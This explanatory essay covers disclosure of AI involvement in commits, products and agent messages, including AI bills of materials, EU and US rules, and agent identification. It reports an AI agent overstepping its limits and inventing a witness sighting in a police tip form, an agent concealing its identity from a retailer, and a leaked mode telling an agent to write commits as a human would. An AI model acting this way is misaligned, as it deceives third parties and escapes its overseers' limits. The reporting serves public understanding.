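Rudra (2026), in *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*, reports that the April default put Copilot's name on commits that people had written entirely by themselves, even when they had turned VS Code's AI features off. VS Code added the credit after the programmer had finished the commit message, so nobody could see it and delete it before committing. One developer threw away a message that Copilot had drafted, wrote a new one and still found Copilot listed as co-author in the history.

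Rudra says Microsoft made the change without a release note. Users in the Hacker News thread *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author* found one, but complained that it was missing from the page's highlights. Either way, a programmer could easily have learned about the setting only after seeing Copilot listed as a co-author.

Vasyura apologised for switching the feature on without enough scrutiny, and wrote that there had been "no ill intent by evil corporation", only a wish to support something some customers expected. That is believable, since a company may want to know which of its code came from AI. But a trailer that credits Copilot on human work also advertises Copilot. Brauner later complained that the kernel's tags were advertising too.

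A false AI label does more damage on a commit than on a holiday picture. A commit's identifier is a hash that covers its message, so correcting the message changes the identifier of that commit and of every later one built on it. Most teams would rather leave the error in place than disrupt everyone who has a copy. A contractor who had promised a client not to use AI would then have a permanent record suggesting otherwise. Once readers know that a tool labels human work as AI-written, they also have reason to doubt its label on AI work.

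On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. The code included "Undercover Mode", a feature in versions for Anthropic's own staff. It contained instructions for the agent to leave AI attribution and internal codenames out of its commit messages on public projects. Kilo, a company with a rival coding product, summarises the argument that followed in *Claude Code Source Leak*. Critics pointed to an instruction to write messages "as a human developer would" and accused Anthropic of having its AI impersonate people in open-source projects. Other readers replied that most of the file was about keeping unreleased model names and project names out of public view. Anthropic's statement addressed only the leak, which it blamed on human error in packaging a release.

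Confidentiality plausibly explains hiding the models' names, and Ts'o raised the same difficulty about unreleased models three months later. It doesn't explain the instruction to leave out any mention of AI, because "Assisted-by: LLM" would have kept every codename secret and still let maintainers know that AI had helped. The leaked code doesn't show how often staff used the mode, or whether any of their contributions went to projects that required disclosure.

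A company can add or remove these lines with one setting, and the programmer may not notice. A more trustworthy tool would show the proposed trailer in the message before the programmer commits it, describe what the AI did, and let the programmer correct it. Some people would delete an accurate line, as some kernel contributors left out the tag, but they would at least have to do so deliberately.

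### Projects that refuse AI code

Other projects ban or restrict AI-generated code, whether or not it is labelled. Gentoo, a volunteer-maintained version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, a program that imitates one computer on another, has in effect banned them too. NetBSD, an operating system, classes LLM output as "tainted code" and requires written approval from its core developers before anyone adds it. Posch writes that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted such contributions, but gives no count.

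Torvalds has said that Linux will not join them. In a July 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects" and invited anyone who objects to make their own copy of the project or walk away.

A ban on AI code has practical appeal for volunteer reviewers with too much to read. In 2025, David Hildenbrand worried about contributors who can't explain their own patches and pass a reviewer's questions back to the AI. A project that refuses AI code can end such exchanges early. It also avoids deciding how much AI use is too much, at least when contributors admit to using it.

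A ban relies on contributors' honesty, as a label does, but gives them more reason to hide their use of AI. Someone who discloses AI help to the kernel may get a slower review, while Gentoo would reject the code. Cook called a ban on LLM code "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable", and Mark Brown argued that people would use these tools silently whatever the rules were, so it was better to encourage openness. A ban will still keep out AI code from conscientious people, whether the code is good or bad. That may be reasonable for a small project with few reviewers if its main worry is the number of patches. If its main worry is copyright, a ban gives less protection than it appears to, because the undeclared code is still there.

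NetBSD's rule is closer to a disclosure rule, since developers have to declare AI code to get it approved. It also shows why one project's labels can matter to another. Gilbert warned in 2025 that projects that ban AI code would have trouble if people imported AI-assisted kernel code into them. Some of those people would have learned from the tag that AI was involved. Without it, they have to search the mailing list for a cover letter, which may not exist or may not mention AI.

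### Who needs to know what

Suppose a programmer at the company that sells the insurer's claims software asks an AI to write the function that subtracts the deductible, the part of a loss the customer pays. The function subtracts it twice when a claim covers both a roof and a ceiling. A colleague reviews the code before release, engineers maintain it for years, and eventually the claimant receives too little money.

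The reviewer needs to know which lines the AI wrote, what the programmer asked for and how anyone tested the result. If the AI also wrote the tests, the reviewer should check a few claims by hand. This information fits in a cover letter or its equivalent and is useful mostly in the days before the code is accepted. Reviewers also increasingly use AI themselves. Posch describes Sashiko, a bot that reviews kernel patches. He also reports Kicinski's announcement in August that the project had a budget to run several leading models on each patch. If an AI looks at every patch, a label saying only that AI was involved would apply to all of them, so a useful note has to say what the AI did.

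A permanent record would help engineers who find the bug two years later. They could use tags to search for other functions that the same model wrote in the same month, which is harder to do with cover letters buried in old email. Losing that ability is the real drawback of the kernel project's decision. LPAR, a personal blog, bitterly predicts that when terrible defects appear, nobody will readily know whether AI-generated code introduced them. But the tags in use by August would not have identified a model, and most AI-assisted commits probably had no tag at all, so the record could have been valuable only if developers had filled it in properly.

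LPAR also argues that if nobody can separate the AI-generated parts of Linux from the rest, nobody will be able to enforce its licence, which obliges companies that distribute modified versions to share their source code. In the United States, people can't copyright purely AI-generated material, and the Copyright Office tells applicants to say which parts of a mixed work are AI-generated. The worry is reasonable for new code that AI wrote almost entirely, but it goes too far for the kernel as a whole, which contains decades of human work that predates LLMs. The kernel's history shows who wrote that work and when. The blog concedes that the law is unsettled.

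The claimant can't use any of these records. An insurance customer will never see the commit history, and a notice that "AI helped write our software" wouldn't identify a particular mistake. The insurer might learn from an inventory of components which model runs inside the product, but the inventory wouldn't list an AI that only helped write the code. The claimant needs the correct payment, and a company that will investigate and fix a wrong one. Similarly, knowing that about a tenth of recent kernel commits had an AI tag wouldn't help the owner of an Android phone decide whether to install an update.

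Sign-off does more for these people, if only indirectly, because it makes a human answerable for every change. It doesn't prove that the human read the code, since a tired programmer can sign off an AI's patch as easily as an insurance employee can approve an AI's letter. The kernel's current rules partly address this when AI is used to find and fix bugs. The assistant must try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, check that the fix works, and say explicitly if it could not build or test it. The stated reason is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. A phone maker choosing which fixes to ship can also use a note that a fix is untested, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

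## Can a buyer find out which AI is inside a product?

The "draft letter" button looks the same to the insurer's staff whichever model writes the draft. To find out which one it is, the insurer has to ask the vendor, and the answer may soon be out of date. Software companies already have a standard document for answering this kind of question about ordinary code, and governments have begun to extend it to AI.

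### A list of ingredients

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program, the components inside those, and so on. Commercial software usually contains many components that the seller didn't write. When somebody finds a security flaw in one of them, a company with SBOMs can search them to see which of its products are affected, instead of having to write to every vendor and wait for replies.

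The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies updated the recommended contents of such a list in July. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) has eight fields for each component, including its name, version, producer and licence. Nine more fields cover the list itself, including who wrote it, when and with which tool.

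CISA wants the list to cover every component, so that buyers can conclude that a flaw in an unlisted one doesn't affect them. Because that conclusion is safe only if the list is complete, CISA asks whoever writes it to state whether they don't know a missing item or are withholding it. A vendor that doesn't know which version of a model it uses probably won't notice when the version changes, but one that is withholding the version might reveal it under a confidentiality agreement.

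The list also has to be machine-readable, because a large company uses far more software than its staff could check by hand. CISA names two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, and asks buyers to accept any format that is widely used and works with other tools. Both began as formats for ordinary software and now have fields for AI models and datasets. CISA's recommendations also apply to AI products but add no AI-specific fields. For those fields, CISA refers readers to a document the G7 countries published in May.

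### Fifty fields in seven clusters

The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, through the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, outlined the idea in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The group's detailed version, *Software Bill of Materials for AI: Minimum Elements* (2026), has 50 fields in seven clusters.

| Cluster | Number of fields | Main contents |
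|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the list, when and with which tool; the author's signature |
| System-level properties | 9 | The product's name, producer, version and components; where data goes and how the system uses it |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, hash, licence, training and known limitations |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's origin, content, sensitivity and licence |
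| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, and a link to a list of the hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications and where to look up known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results; operating figures such as uptime and speed |

The models cluster also records which earlier model the producer started from. This matters because a vendor can give another company's model some extra training and sell it under a new name. The producer field accepts several names for a model, so it can list both the company that first trained the model and the one that adapted it. CISA's general list allows only one producer per component.

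Someone other than the product's producer can write the list. In the insurance example, the vendor would normally write it, copying most of the model entries from the model company's documents. The insurer could also write its own list, or pay a consultant to do so, but would have to enter "unknown" in many fields.

The G7 document states that its elements are not mandatory, so it doesn't require anyone to produce such a list. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) points out that parallel duties under the EU's AI Act are binding once they take effect. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an ordinary SBOM in their technical documentation, but they don't have to publish it.

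The G7 list is a security tool. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity agency, says the list is for tracing an AI system's parts and responding faster to vulnerabilities and breaches. The working group considered adding a field for how much a system decides on its own, which would help a buyer judge how much damage a compromised system could do. It left the field out, partly because countries may handle the matter differently, for example through safety rules.

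### An inventory for the claims product

Here is part of an inventory that the vendor might give the insurer, with invented names:

| Cluster | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Author of the list | Claims Vendor Ltd |
| Metadata | Last updated | 14 September 2026 |
| System | Name and version | LetterDesk 8.2 |
| System | Components | Letter editor, policy search, hosted language model |
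| System | Data flow | Claim file and policy go to Model Company's servers; a draft comes back |
| Models | Producer | Model Company Inc. |
| Models | Name and version | Example-LM 4.1 |
| Models | Hash | Unknown |
| Datasets | Origin | Unknown |
| Security | Controls | Filter for instructions hidden in claim files |
| Performance | Uptime | 99.9% |

The insurer learns from this that claimants' files leave the vendor's systems, and which company receives them. If researchers report that Example-LM 4.1 tends to misread exclusion clauses, the insurer can find out within minutes that it uses that model and start rechecking letters.

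But it can't tell which letters to recheck, because the list is the same for all of them. To connect the model with the letter about the roof, the vendor would have to save a note with each draft, recording the date, the model version and whether anyone edited the text. This should take little work, since model companies' services commonly return the model's name with each response. These notes would be separate from the list, much as a label on an individual commit is separate from a list of a program's components.

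As with a signed photograph, the vendor's signature wouldn't prove that the list was right. CISA suggests that buyers use tools that analyse finished software to look for unlisted components. These tools are less helpful with a hosted model, because it isn't in the software. A scan might find the internet address to which LetterDesk sends claim files, but it can't identify the model running there.

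### Did the model change last week?

The inventory is dated 14 September, and by December the model company may have replaced Example-LM 4.1 or altered it without changing its name. Model companies often offer both a fixed version, usually with a date in its name, and a general name that always points to the newest release. If the vendor's software uses the general name, a new model can start writing the insurer's letters without the vendor changing its code.

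A hash of the model's file would reveal a new model, but the model company keeps the file on its own servers, so the vendor can't calculate the hash. Both CISA and the G7 tell authors to write "unknown" in that case. If the insurer ran a downloadable model on its own computers, it could calculate the hash every night and compare it with the one in the list. The hash would stay the same, however, if the vendor changed the instructions it adds to each claim file, which can also alter the letters.

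CISA recommends a new SBOM for every version of a product, and a revised one whenever its author learns something new about a component. CISA concedes that this is hard for software that runs on the vendor's servers, because vendors update it so often that the lists could overwhelm everyone involved. An insurer with 200 such products, each updated once a day, would receive 73,000 lists a year. CISA mentions automated snapshots as a possible remedy. These would let the insurer fetch the latest list when needed, but the list would still contain only what the vendor knows.

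The insurer can also look for changes without relying on anyone's list. Each week it could run 200 randomly chosen old claims through the product and compare the drafts with the correct answers. If about 95% of drafts are normally right, the weekly score should usually stay between about 92% and 98%. A drop to 85% would be obvious, but a drop to 93% would be hard to distinguish from chance.

### What the vendor can demand under Article 53

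Under Article 53 of the AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must document it for other companies that want to build it into their own systems. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. The documents must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enough information to meet their own legal duties. They must cover at least:

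- the tasks the model is meant for and the rules on acceptable use;
- its release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters;
- the form and maximum size of its inputs and outputs;
- the technical requirements for building it into a product;
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the company selected it.

The vendor could copy much of this into the models and datasets clusters of its inventory. It might have to leave gaps, because Article 53 lets model companies protect trade secrets. Many open-source models are exempt from this duty, provided their weights and architecture are public and they don't pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

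The model company owes this duty to the vendor. The insurer and the claimant have no claim to the documents under this article, because neither builds the model into anything. The model company must also keep the documents up to date, but Article 53 sets no notice period before it changes a model. Most of what the AI Act requires companies to tell people directly is in Article 50.

The insurer can also learn about AI components through European data protection law. A vendor that handles claimants' personal data for the insurer needs the insurer's permission to pass it to another company. If the insurer has given general permission, the vendor must announce each new recipient in advance so that the insurer can object. The insurer should hear about a new AI feature that sends claim files to an outside model company, even if the vendor never advertises the feature. It might not hear about a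 new model from a company that already receives the data, or about one that the vendor runs itself.

Comparing successive inventories could also reveal a new AI feature, but it would be a poor way to measure how often vendors add AI without announcing it, because a vendor that fails to announce a feature may also fail to list it.

### What the US government asks of its suppliers

A buyer with enough bargaining power can write the missing duties into its contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the US federal government, has spent 2026 drafting a contract clause for AI. The clause is mainly meant to protect government data, but it also deals with disclosure.

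GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required the most disclosure. Within 30 days of winning a contract, contractors had to disclose every AI system they used to perform it, and they had to give 30 days' notice of planned material changes to that information. A system that worked in several steps also had to summarise them, including which model it had chosen and why. With a similar clause, an insurer using a product that switched between models could find out which one had drafted a particular letter.

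In June, GSA published a new draft for comment in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The draft covered only large language models. It exempted models that were embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors, or were incidental to the purchase, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). Buyers are most likely to overlook AI in these exempt products. For products still covered, contractors would have to give 30 days' notice before adding, replacing or materially changing a model.

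GSA's final clause took effect on 19 October. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that it covers products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, expressly including document and productivity tools. It does not apply if the contractor uses AI only in its internal systems, or if the government neither needs nor uses the AI function. The clause would therefore probably not cover a consultancy that wrote a report with AI, as Deloitte did for the Australian government. Will reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) that the official in charge of the contract can decide otherwise.

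Will's account of the final clause doesn't mention a list of AI systems. Under the clause as Will describes it, contractors must report within seven days any material change that makes a model's outputs materially more biased or less truthful, weakens its safeguards or worsens its performance. They wouldn't have to report switching to a new model they considered just as good. The insurer would want to know about that switch too, because two models with the same average score can make different mistakes.

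The final clause also reserves the government's right to run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety. Such testing may be the better protection against silent changes, since it doesn't depend on the contractor noticing or reporting them.

The contractor must pass its duties on to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this approach in the consultation, writing, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." If the insurer used the same rule, the duties would bind the model company that receives its claim files, but not a company that only published a model for the vendor to download.

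### An experiment with good and bad AI

An insurer with a complete inventory still has to decide whether the product is any good. When sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't, economists call the market a "market for lemons", after George Akerlof's 1970 paper, which used second-hand cars as its example. Buyers who can't recognise a bad car won't pay the full price of a good one, so owners of good cars stop selling and the average quality falls.

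Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested the buyers' side of this problem with 330 people recruited online. Each person made 30 decisions, judging whether ten skin images showed cancer, whether to approve ten loans, and whether ten hotel reviews were genuine. Each time, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned a small payment for every correct answer and found out after each decision whether it was right.

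Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. The researchers set the good systems to be right about 90% of the time and the lemons about 15%, and expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score. A third of the lemons also had a high score, because the score didn't capture the failures caused by their poor training data. Another group, with nine lemons, saw both the score and a rating of the training data, which together identified the good system with certainty.

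| Lemons among the ten systems | Delegated decisions that went to a lemon, names only | The same, with accuracy scores | Expected from a random choice among high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75% |

People who saw only names did about as well as chance. Seeing the score helped a lot when there were few lemons. Over ten decisions, it added about 1.2 correct answers with three lemons, which is more than the scores alone can explain, and about 0.8 with six. With nine lemons the gain was about 0.3, which could easily be chance.

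The accuracy score helped people choose better systems, but it had no clear effect on how often they used AI. When nine of the systems were lemons, the people who saw only names and those who also saw accuracy scores, taken together, delegated about a third of their decisions. Delegating was a mistake even for people who could see the scores, because picking at random among the four high-scoring systems would have been right only about 34% of the time, compared with the 55% expected from deciding alone.

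People with full information made the opposite mistake. They could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, yet they used AI for only 57.7% of decisions and lost about a fifth of what they could have earned. The paper suggests overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons, but the experiment didn't test them.

The information that helped in the experiment was about how well each system worked. None of the 50 fields in the G7 list is specifically for a product's accuracy at the buyer's task. The performance cluster covers security and operations, so a vendor could complete it by reporting 99.9% uptime, without saying how often the letters are right. The models cluster has room for known limitations and a link to the model's documentation, where the insurer might find test scores. A real model's name is also more useful than the names in the experiment,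 because the insurer can look up what other people have found about it.

Real scores may be less trustworthy than those in the experiment, where participants knew how often a lemon would have a high score. Sellers can choose which test results to publish and, as Erlei and colleagues note, have an incentive to hide the bad ones. On the other hand, the researchers replaced all ten systems after every decision, so participants couldn't find a good one and stay with it. An insurer keeps the same product for years and can learn from complaints which kinds of letter go wrong, as long as the vendor doesn't change the model.

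## Should an AI agent say what it is?

An inventory of components goes to whoever bought the product, but an AI agent also affects people who bought nothing. The claimant whose insurer won't pay for the ceiling might ask a personal agent to collect quotes, and the agent might email a plasterer to ask for a price and a date. The claimant knowingly chose to use AI, but the plasterer made no such choice, has no contract with the company behind the agent, and may not suspect that an agent is involved.

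The plasterer has practical reasons to care whether an AI agent sent the request. An agent can write to 50 plasterers as easily as to three, and if each spends 20 minutes on a quote, together they spend almost 17 hours on one ceiling. A plasterer who knew about the agent might send a standard price list and put off a visit until a person had confirmed. The plasterer would also benefit from knowing whether the claimant has read the replies, and whether "yes, Tuesday is fine" commits anyone to Tuesday. The line "I am an AI agent acting for Sam Reed, who will confirm any booking" covers most of this, while the word "AI" alone would not.

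Some plasterers would delete any email with such a line, which would disadvantage Sam, particularly if Sam uses an agent because of a disability or poor English. But leaving the line out puts the burden of Sam's convenience on plasterers who haven't agreed to it.

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, two personal agents launched in 2026, have brought this situation to ordinary consumers. Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects. An email from Sam's account carries Sam's name and address whether Sam or the agent wrote it. Unless the text mentions the agent, the plasterer has almost no way of knowing that the agent wrote it, so disclosure depends heavily on the wording that the product adds by default.

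### What the makers of 30 agents have published

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on how agents identify themselves. Searches with language models produced 95 candidate products. To qualify, a product had to work with little supervision, pursue broad goals, act through tools and adapt to new tasks. It also had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming skills, with either a large audience or an important developer. Thirty products qualified: 12 chat assistants with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

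Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product from documentation, websites, demos and company policies, and a second person checked every entry. Developers had four weeks to correct the drafts, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products. The results describe the position at the end of 2025:

| Finding | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented default of disclosing that the agent is AI | 21 |
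| Stable published identifiers (a user-agent string and a range of internet addresses) | 7 |
| A user-agent string like the Chrome browser's, sent from a home or local address | 6 |
| Support for watermarks on generated media | 3 |
| Cryptographic signatures on web requests | 1 |

A user-agent string is a short line of text that a program sends to a website with each request, normally to identify the browser. Watermarks matter least here, because an email or a booking usually contains no generated pictures or sound.

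The paper summarises the first row by saying that most agents "do not disclose their AI nature" by default, but its evidence doesn't show this. The researchers wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" when they had confirmed that something was absent. They did not test the products, so an agent that opened every email by introducing itself as an AI would still be among the 21 if its maker had never written about this. We can't tell from the figure whether most of the 21 disclose that they are AI or none do.

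A field can also be filled in on weak evidence. For Anthropic's Claude Code, the entry on disclosure to people cites a usage policy that forbids using Claude to convince someone that they are communicating with a human. That policy is a rule for Anthropic's customers and doesn't show what a stranger would see in an email that Claude Code sent.

Researchers could test this directly at fairly low cost by having each of the 30 agents send 20 enquiries to addresses and web forms the researchers controlled, then reading the 600 messages. Until somebody does this, the safest conclusion from the Index is that a plasterer can't count on a notice. An email without one might have come from a person or from any of 21 products whose makers haven't promised to include one.

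Staufer and colleagues also found that business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer that deploys the agent. This makes some sense, because the platform doesn't know whom the agent will contact. But the customer may not know that anyone expects a notice, or may think a notice would be bad for business. The platform could include one by default, so that a customer who didn't want it would have to remove it.

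### Personas and sincere questions

Developers also write rules for the model itself, which are meant to apply in every product that uses it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets a business give the model another name and personality. The insurer could therefore call its telephone agent Robin, but it may not have Robin deceive callers into thinking they are talking to a human. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026, also allowed a developer to assign a persona as long as it didn't harm the user's interests. They prohibited the model from lying to users, even if a developer instructed it to.

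A user who asks the model to play a human detective in a story isn't deceived when the detective claims to be human. This is why the constitution says Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks *sincerely*. A caller who interrupts Robin to ask "am I talking to a real person?" is asking sincerely and should get a true answer.

Neither the constitution nor those editions of the Model Spec required the model to say it is an AI at the start of every exchange. The constitution asks Claude to share relevant information by default, but accepts that a business may have legitimate reasons to withhold some of it.

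A duty to answer protects only people who think to ask, and those most fully deceived are the least likely to ask. It works fairly well for a phone call, where an odd pause or a strange reply may make the caller suspicious, but it does little for a plasterer reading a polite three-line email. These rules also focus on the user, and the plasterer isn't one. The constitution does ask Claude to be honest with outsiders, such as the other side in a negotiation, but what honesty requires is less obvious in an email sent under Sam's name.

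A sensible default would be for an AI agent to identify itself whenever it sends a message that no person has approved. Companies that make agents like to compare them to human assistants. Staufer and colleagues quote Perplexity, an AI search company, as arguing that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch web pages for a user. The comparison holds for an email that Sam reads and approves, because Sam then stands behind the words, and nobody calls it deception to send a letter that an assistant drafted. But if the agent exchanges five emails with the plasterer while Sam is asleep, the plasterer wrongly believes that Sam is considering each offer.

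### The shopper that Amazon wanted to identify

The best-known dispute over whether an agent must identify itself concerns Comet, Perplexity's browser. Comet's Assistant can log into a customer's Amazon account, search for products and buy them. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that Perplexity's AI products did not have permission to use the store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify the Assistant and block it.

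Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its Assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

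On 4 August, the appeals court cancelled the order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court considered the customer, not Perplexity, to have "accessed" Amazon. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon tried again and lost on 10 September. It quotes the August opinion as saying that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice". The Assistant can therefore keep shopping on Amazon for now, and the case has gone back to the district court.

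The court decided that Amazon would probably fail under two anti-hacking laws, which doesn't mean it approved of agents hiding what they are. Retail Insight Network notes that the court limited its ruling to the facts before it and set no broader principles for AI agents. Even EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity, acknowledges that Amazon might have other viable claims. Amazon has also complained that the Assistant broke its terms of service, and that complaint doesn't depend on who "accessed" the site.

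The line of text that would have identified the Assistant would also have let Amazon block it. Amazon has a reasonable interest in knowing which purchases an agent made, for instance when a customer disputes one. It may also have commercial reasons to turn agents away, since software that goes straight to the cheapest kettle doesn't browse other products. Perplexity's customers have an interest in choosing how they shop. If agents that identify themselves are reliably blocked, developers will avoid identifying them, just as programmers have reason to hide AI code from projects that ban it.

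A rule could require agents to identify themselves and also limit the grounds on which a large shop may refuse them. Without such a limit, asking Perplexity to identify the Assistant amounts to asking it to stop offering the product on Amazon. Perplexity's silence also did less harm than the same silence would do to the plasterer. The customer knew about the agent and the order was real, so nobody at Amazon was misled in a conversation.

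### How an agent can sign its requests

Even if Perplexity had agreed, a user-agent string would have been weak evidence, because any program can send any text. Six products in the Index looked like an ordinary Chrome browser, and a scraper can send a well-known agent's name. A website can check whether a request comes from the developer's internet addresses only if the developer publishes them. At the end of 2025, Anthropic named its agents in user-agent strings but did not publish fixed address ranges. The check also fails for an agent that runs in a browser on the customer's computer, because its requests come from the customer's internet address.

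A cryptographic signature solves the problem of copying. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the Index that used one. The agent follows a standard called HTTP Message Signatures, which uses a private and a public key much as Content Credentials do. Its software signs chosen parts of each request, such as the site's name and the time, and the website checks the signature with OpenAI's published key. An impostor could still copy an old request with its signature, so the sender normally includes an expiry time.

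The site can't learn from the signature who the user is or what the user asked for. The signature covers the words that the agent types into a form only if the sender adds a hash of them. A request without a signature may have come from a person or from one of the many agents that don't sign. Staufer and colleagues point out that signatures can also be used to prove afterwards what an agent did. The website has to keep them for this to work.

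A signature also goes to a server, so the person who relies on the message may never see it. Suppose the agent fills in the contact form on the plasterer's website. The signed request goes to a hosting company's computer, where the form software copies the name, telephone number and message into an email to the plasterer. The signature isn't one of the form's fields, so at best it stays in a server log that the plasterer has never opened. Although every technical step has worked, the plasterer still thinks that Sam typed the message.

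The company that makes the form software could fix this for every small business that uses it by checking the signature and adding "sent by ChatGPT Agent" to the email. The agent could also identify itself in the message. That statement would remain when the message was forwarded, copied or printed, but nobody could verify it. The signature can be verified, but the plasterer can't see it. Agents should use both, since neither takes much effort.

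### A false tip about a murder

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open cases. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message from Anthropic's report. The model falsely claimed, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," named a street from the page, and asked the police to get in touch.

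Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not banned form submissions in general.

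Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the tip entered the police department's records, but the notification email went to spam. Anthropic found the tip in its own logs 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until then. The police confirmed that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

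If a detective had read the tip in July, they would have had one clue in its wording. The witness claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", but the page contained no description of the killer. A careful detective might have noticed that and still assumed the tip came from a confused member of the public, since people send the police muddled tips too. Nothing in the quoted message pointed to AI, let alone to Anthropic. The spam filter kept the tip from investigators, but filters sometimes catch genuine messages, and a spam mark doesn't show where a message came from.

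Whoever ran the website could have learned from a signature on the request that the visitor was an agent and which company to call. The police could then have traced the tip in July instead of waiting for Anthropic to search its logs. But a detective would have seen that information only if the site had copied it into the tip record, whereas a sentence in the message giving the same information would have reached the detective directly.

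That sentence would also have discredited the tip. A language model can't have seen a man on a street in Philadelphia, so disclosing AI involvement would almost have settled whether "I recall seeing someone" was true. Disclosure rarely reveals so much about accuracy. A claimant who learns that AI drafted a claims letter, for example, still knows little about whether the letter is right.

The rule about sincere questions gave no protection because a web form involves no conversation. The police could add a question to the form, such as "Is an AI system filling this in?" A model that followed its developer's rules would have to answer yes. The question would not stop every false tip, since a model that invents a sighting may also give a false answer, but it would be easy to add to a signature check. Haiku 4.5 came out about three months before Anthropic published the constitution, so the incident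 is not a clean test of whether models follow that document. It is still a reason not to assume that a developer's models will follow its written rules.

It would have been better in July if no tip had been sent, labelled or not. After the discovery, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This addresses the cause more directly than a label would.

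A police force would be unwise to reject every tip an AI agent submits, because a witness who speaks little English or is afraid to call might ask an agent to fill in the form. The detective would need to know that an agent wrote the words, that a person saw the events, and how to reach that person to hear the account again without the agent.

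## Which disclosures does the law require, and from whom?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required the company behind Sam's agent to make sure that a plasterer in the European Union knows the emails come from an AI. The article also covers machine-readable marks, deepfakes and some published text. Each duty falls on either the provider or the deployer, so an insurer and the vendor of its claims software have different obligations for the same letter.

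| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated or altered audio, images, video and text, and make the marks detectable | Provider | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| Tell people when a system reads their emotions or categorises them from biometric data | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
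| Label deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

An amending law, the AI Omnibus, gave providers of older systems four extra months to meet the marking requirement. Nobody has to go back and label a deepfake made before August. But an article on a matter of public interest that AI wrote in July may need a label if a website published it in September.

The European Commission approved its guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026. They are available in 23 languages on its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means. Many of the boundaries that matter to companies appear only in the guidelines, so a court could still change them.

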